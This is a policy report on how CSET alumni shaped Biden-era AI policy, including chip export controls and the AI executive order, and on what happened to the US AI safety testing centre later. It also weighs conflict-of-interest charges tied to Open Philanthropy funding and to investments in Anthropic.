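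The order also called for a "national surge in AI talent" in the federal government. It directed Reed's office to convene a group to speed up hiring, and the Office of Personnel Management to consider letting agencies hire AI specialists directly, with fewer of the usual steps. Matheny had made a similar recommendation in March 2023, proposing short-term and part-time government appointments for AI experts from the private sector.

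In another letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz objected that agencies with so many new tasks might borrow staff from outside organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He repeated critics' concern that these fellows would serve their organisations' funders.

Section 4 left military and intelligence uses of AI largely to a separate national security memorandum. Biden put the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy in charge of preparing it, with a draft due within 270 days, by late July 2024. CSET alumni held senior posts under both officials, Chhabra under the national security adviser and Buchanan under the deputy chief of staff. Collins, back at the NSC after his fellowship, may also have worked on the memorandum.

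Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024. It directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. An accompanying framework set limits, including a ban on removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing.

### Imbrie at the United Nations

Imbrie worked in diplomacy, at the US mission to the United Nations. The mission's main achievement on AI was a nonbinding resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. The United States led the negotiations on the resolution, which called for helping poorer countries benefit from AI and for making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", words also used in the title of Biden's order.

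The job fits Imbrie's CSET research on alliances. There is no good basis for crediting him with a part in the resolution, though, because his published biographies do not mention it or give the date he left the mission.

### What lasted

President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Another order required officials to review all policies, regulations and other agency actions taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

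The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

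Goldman attributes the administration's change of mind to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models with such abilities should be released only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug." The return to testing is weak evidence that Biden's officials had persuaded their successors, because a new danger had given Trump's advisers their own reason to want testing.

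In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order seeks voluntary access to the models themselves, whereas Biden had used the law to demand reports from companies.

Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which temporarily took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other AI companies. This result went well beyond section 4 and was closer to Alstott's proposal to let the government hold back unsafe models.

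In April 2026 the administration dismissed the testing centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Congress had approved up to $10 million in January to expand the centre, but the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

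In September the White House issued another order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented them as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

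## Where did they go after government, and did their funding create conflicts of interest?

Chhabra now works for the AI company Anthropic, and Buchanan has advised it. Matheny runs RAND, Khan is at the Institute for Progress, Imbrie is back at Georgetown and Collins heads an AI research startup. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was CSET's main donor through that organisation and an early investor in Anthropic. Critics were already saying that people he had funded went into government and made policy that helped his investment, and the Anthropic roles have intensified that complaint. In Buchanan's case, documents that became public only in 2026 contradict the claim that Moskovitz paid the officials' salaries.

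### What they have argued since leaving

Chhabra heads national security policy at Anthropic and is a distinguished visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, according to the Aspen Security Forum. In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he wanted to keep the chip controls and extend them to the components and servicing of chipmaking machines. He did not believe the United States could keep China dependent on American technology. He said Beijing tended to buy a product until Chinese companies could make it, then push out the foreign supplier. The group's thinking had changed considerably in five years, since Khan's CSET papers had recommended selling China most chips to maintain that dependence.

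Khan has continued to defend the controls while at the Institute for Progress. Buchanan, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, has written with Collins about what the government should do at home.

In *The AI Grand Bargain*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Buchanan and Collins (2025) accept that private companies built America's lead in AI with little direct help from the state. They think this approach is reaching its limits because the companies now need things only the government can supply or speed up, most urgently electricity. Anthropic has estimated that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in some months it has added over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity.

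The essay calls for faster permits and grid connections, with companies rather than citizens paying for the construction. It also calls for easier immigration for scientists, citing a Georgetown study in which 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. The government would help companies protect their model weights from foreign spies. In exchange, the companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use AI and work more closely with the Commerce Department's testing centre.

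Buchanan and Collins compare this arrangement to the American railways of the 1800s, which private companies mostly planned and built while the government supplied permits, laws and safety rules. The railway rules were mandatory, but Buchanan and Collins would leave AI model testing voluntary for now.

Six months later, in May 2026, Buchanan and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, published a New York Times article titled "This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I." It called for tighter chip controls and mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Biden's order had only required companies to report test results. Ball's co-authorship also shows that these ideas have supporters well outside CSET and its donors.

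*The Bitter Struggle* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026), which Crown scheduled for November 10, argues that democracies must lead in AI, but that how they win may matter most. In its summary, Crown describes the deepest conflict as one within democracies, between security and liberty and between speed and caution, and says the book includes scenes from the Situation Room and the Oval Office. Buchanan and Collins have a stake in how readers judge the decisions made there.

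### The grants to CSET and RAND

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, list the following gifts on their grant pages.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million | General support, over three years |
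| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| No date given | RAND | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, a graduate school, China studies and a research fund |
| 2024 | RAND | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Emerging technology fellowships and research |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
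| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |

The CSET grants add up to about $102 million and the RAND gifts to $46 million. The press usually reports $97 million for CSET, because CSET announced the 2021 increase as $42 million. Politico reported $10 million for RAND's biosecurity work in May 2023, while Open Philanthropy lists $14 million, possibly for the same gift after an increase.

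When Open Philanthropy explained its support for CSET in 2019, it said national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. It also worried that the government might get heavily involved in AI too early, especially through regulation, and that CSET could contribute to this. Within five years, CSET alumni had worked on export controls meant to preserve "as large of a lead as possible" and, in Buchanan's case, on the first broad federal order on AI. If Open Philanthropy had hoped to turn its 2019 views into policy through these people, it did not succeed.

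Open Philanthropy chose the people carefully. It wrote that Matheny "broadly shares our interest" in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost, and that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. He left in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET the $38.92 million that August.

The funding continued when he moved to RAND, where he decides how to spend every gift in the table. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* gives his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House as a reason for the April 2023 gift. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the $10.5 million to October 2023, the month Biden signed the AI executive order. The largest of the later, smaller gifts went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and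 Security Policy Center*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million.

Another CSET donor, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, gave $2 million for the project on cybersecurity and AI that Buchanan led, according to CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists another $3 million in March 2022, when Buchanan was already at the White House.

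### The connections to Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic named him in its announcement, along with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the lead investor, Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz later served as a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

In October 2023 he promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle that reinvests the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). The Washington Examiner reported that he wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He made the transfer after Biden's term ended, so he held the stake himself throughout the years the alumni were making policy.

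Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz's investment was expected to be worth billions. He told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and he has worried publicly that AI is advancing too fast for society to control. He no longer profits personally because he gave the stake to charity, but the charity has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

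Open Philanthropy and Anthropic also had people in common. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the first CSET grant and recommended the $10.5 million for RAND, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023 and has since left. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later took a job there, as Fortune (2025) reported.

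Matheny took a more direct role in September 2023, when he became one of five initial members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors and eventually most of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls the members "financially disinterested", and the trust's arrangements are meant to keep them from having a financial stake in the company. Their duty is to make Anthropic balance its stockholders' interests against the public's.

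He stepped down in December 2023, after about three months. Anthropic said he left to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a notice quoted in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Cruz's September 2024 letter still listed the seat as current, nine months after the resignation.

The timing is still awkward for Matheny. He was an Anthropic trustee in October 2023, when Biden signed an order that RAND staff had helped draft and that would apply to Anthropic's largest future models. That month he told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He had no shares to profit from and had left government more than a year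 earlier, but he had accepted a role in governing a company the order would affect. His resignation as a trustee suggests that he came to see this as a problem.

### The criticism, from 2023 to 2026

The public dispute began in October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Most of the article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Horizon pays the salaries of fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

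Horizon's fellows and CSET's alumni are separate groups, and most of the six had joined the administration before Horizon existed. However, a co-founder and a senior director of Horizon previously worked at CSET, Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and CSET has hosted Horizon's fellows. Even so, Horizon's pay arrangements are not evidence of who paid Buchanan or Chhabra.

Politico's sources raised two objections that apply to CSET and RAND. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for government licensing of advanced AI, which only a few large companies could handle. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought lawmakers might act on the network's advice without knowing about its conflicts of interest. Both also thought talk of human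 extinction distracted from harms such as bias.

CSET replied that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. RAND said it had strict rules against influence by funders and described Matheny as a financially disinterested trustee. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to think that financial gain motivated the organisation or its grantees. He added that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. CSET's reply did not address the donor's main influence, which was choosing which people and which subject to fund.

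In July 2024 Cruz opened an investigation into the complaint, writing to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department about staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The White House had said that agencies had finished all the executive order's 180-day tasks, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* describes his suspicion that borrowed staff had filled the gap and that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside" through them.

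The Senate Commerce Committee's letter to Commerce (2024) relied on press reports, including a New York Post article for its claim that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI fellows at the NSC, the Defense Department and Commerce. A footnote mentions Collins's five years at DeepMind but not his time at CSET. Cruz asked Commerce for a list of borrowed staff and copies of their agreements. He did not write to the NSC or OSTP, where most of the CSET alumni had worked, so even full answers would have left most of them out.

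In November 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, widened the attack by blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, including Moskovitz, who had supposedly spent $1 billion on propaganda. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks drew on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors.

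Sacks cited a poll as evidence of the campaign's effect. It found that 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll cannot show that donors caused the difference. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum." Sacks's accusation was about public opinion and had little bearing on who wrote the chip controls.

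In April 2026, the Washington Examiner used documents to describe how Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House. It noted that Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and that Anthropic later supported export controls. Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and had used a hiring authority that Trump's administration also used. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

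### How well the charge holds up

Contrary to the salary claim, Moskovitz and CSET's other donors did not subsidise Buchanan's White House work. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. He still had a weaker tie to the donors, because he kept his job at a university whose centre depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan is the only official whose documents are public, and there are no comparable payment records for Lohn or Hunt, the two other CSET researchers known to have gone on loan.

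Whether the officials' views came before the money depends on whether the money is Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET or Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. The grant came before all of CSET's papers on chips and paid for the institution where Khan wrote his. Matheny and Chhabra had both worked in national security long before the grant, and Buchanan says his own views changed between 2018 and 2020, a period that began before the grant and ended after it. Khan published his first paper on chip controls in 2019 and Buchanan made his case in Foreign Affairs in August 2020, both before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, so a wish to protect that investment cannot explain where the idea came from.

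The chip controls probably helped Anthropic, because they make it harder for Chinese companies to build competing models. In early 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. But the controls are unlikely to have been part of a plan to enrich one investor, since OpenAI, Google and every other American developer got the same protection, and Anthropic expected to concentrate on research for the time being when it raised its first round.

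The evidence on AI regulation points the other way. Matheny recommended licensing to Congress in 2023, and Alstott circulated a detailed proposal for it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". RAND's leaders were asking for a policy that a founder of the donor's company had rejected. Raji could still be right that licensing would protect large companies in the long run, even if their founders oppose it. But Biden's order contained no licensing, and its reporting rules applied only to models and computing clusters far larger than a small start-up could build. In June 2026, the Commerce Department did use its powers against a model developer, Anthropic, which had to take its models down.

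The later jobs deserve more attention than critics have given them. Chhabra coordinated the chip controls and now represents a company that campaigns for them. This does not prove that he had the job in mind in 2022, since his views on China were already firm. But it gives him a financial reason to defend the controls today, as Buchanan's advisory work does for Buchanan. Buchanan disclosed that work in *The AI Grand Bargain*, one sentence after citing Anthropic's estimate of the power AI will need.

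The critics' case is strongest on disclosure. The large grants and Moskovitz's investment were public, but the personnel agreements were not. Agencies do not have to report them to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), and Axios' *Scoop* cites a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that OPM lacked data on how often agencies used the law. The terms of Buchanan's loan became public only through a freedom-of-information request, more than a year after he left the White House.

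RAND also circulated its licensing proposal privately. In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million gift, Alstott emailed the proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep the document and its authorship "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the draft was unfinished, and denied that the gift had affected its recommendations.

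None of these critics identified a conflict-of-interest rule that any of the six had broken. The rule for borrowed staff covers the financial interests of their home institution, which for Buchanan was Georgetown, but does not appear to cover the investments of Georgetown's donors. A public register of personnel agreements, listing who pays the employee and who funds the home institution, would have settled the salary question in 2021.
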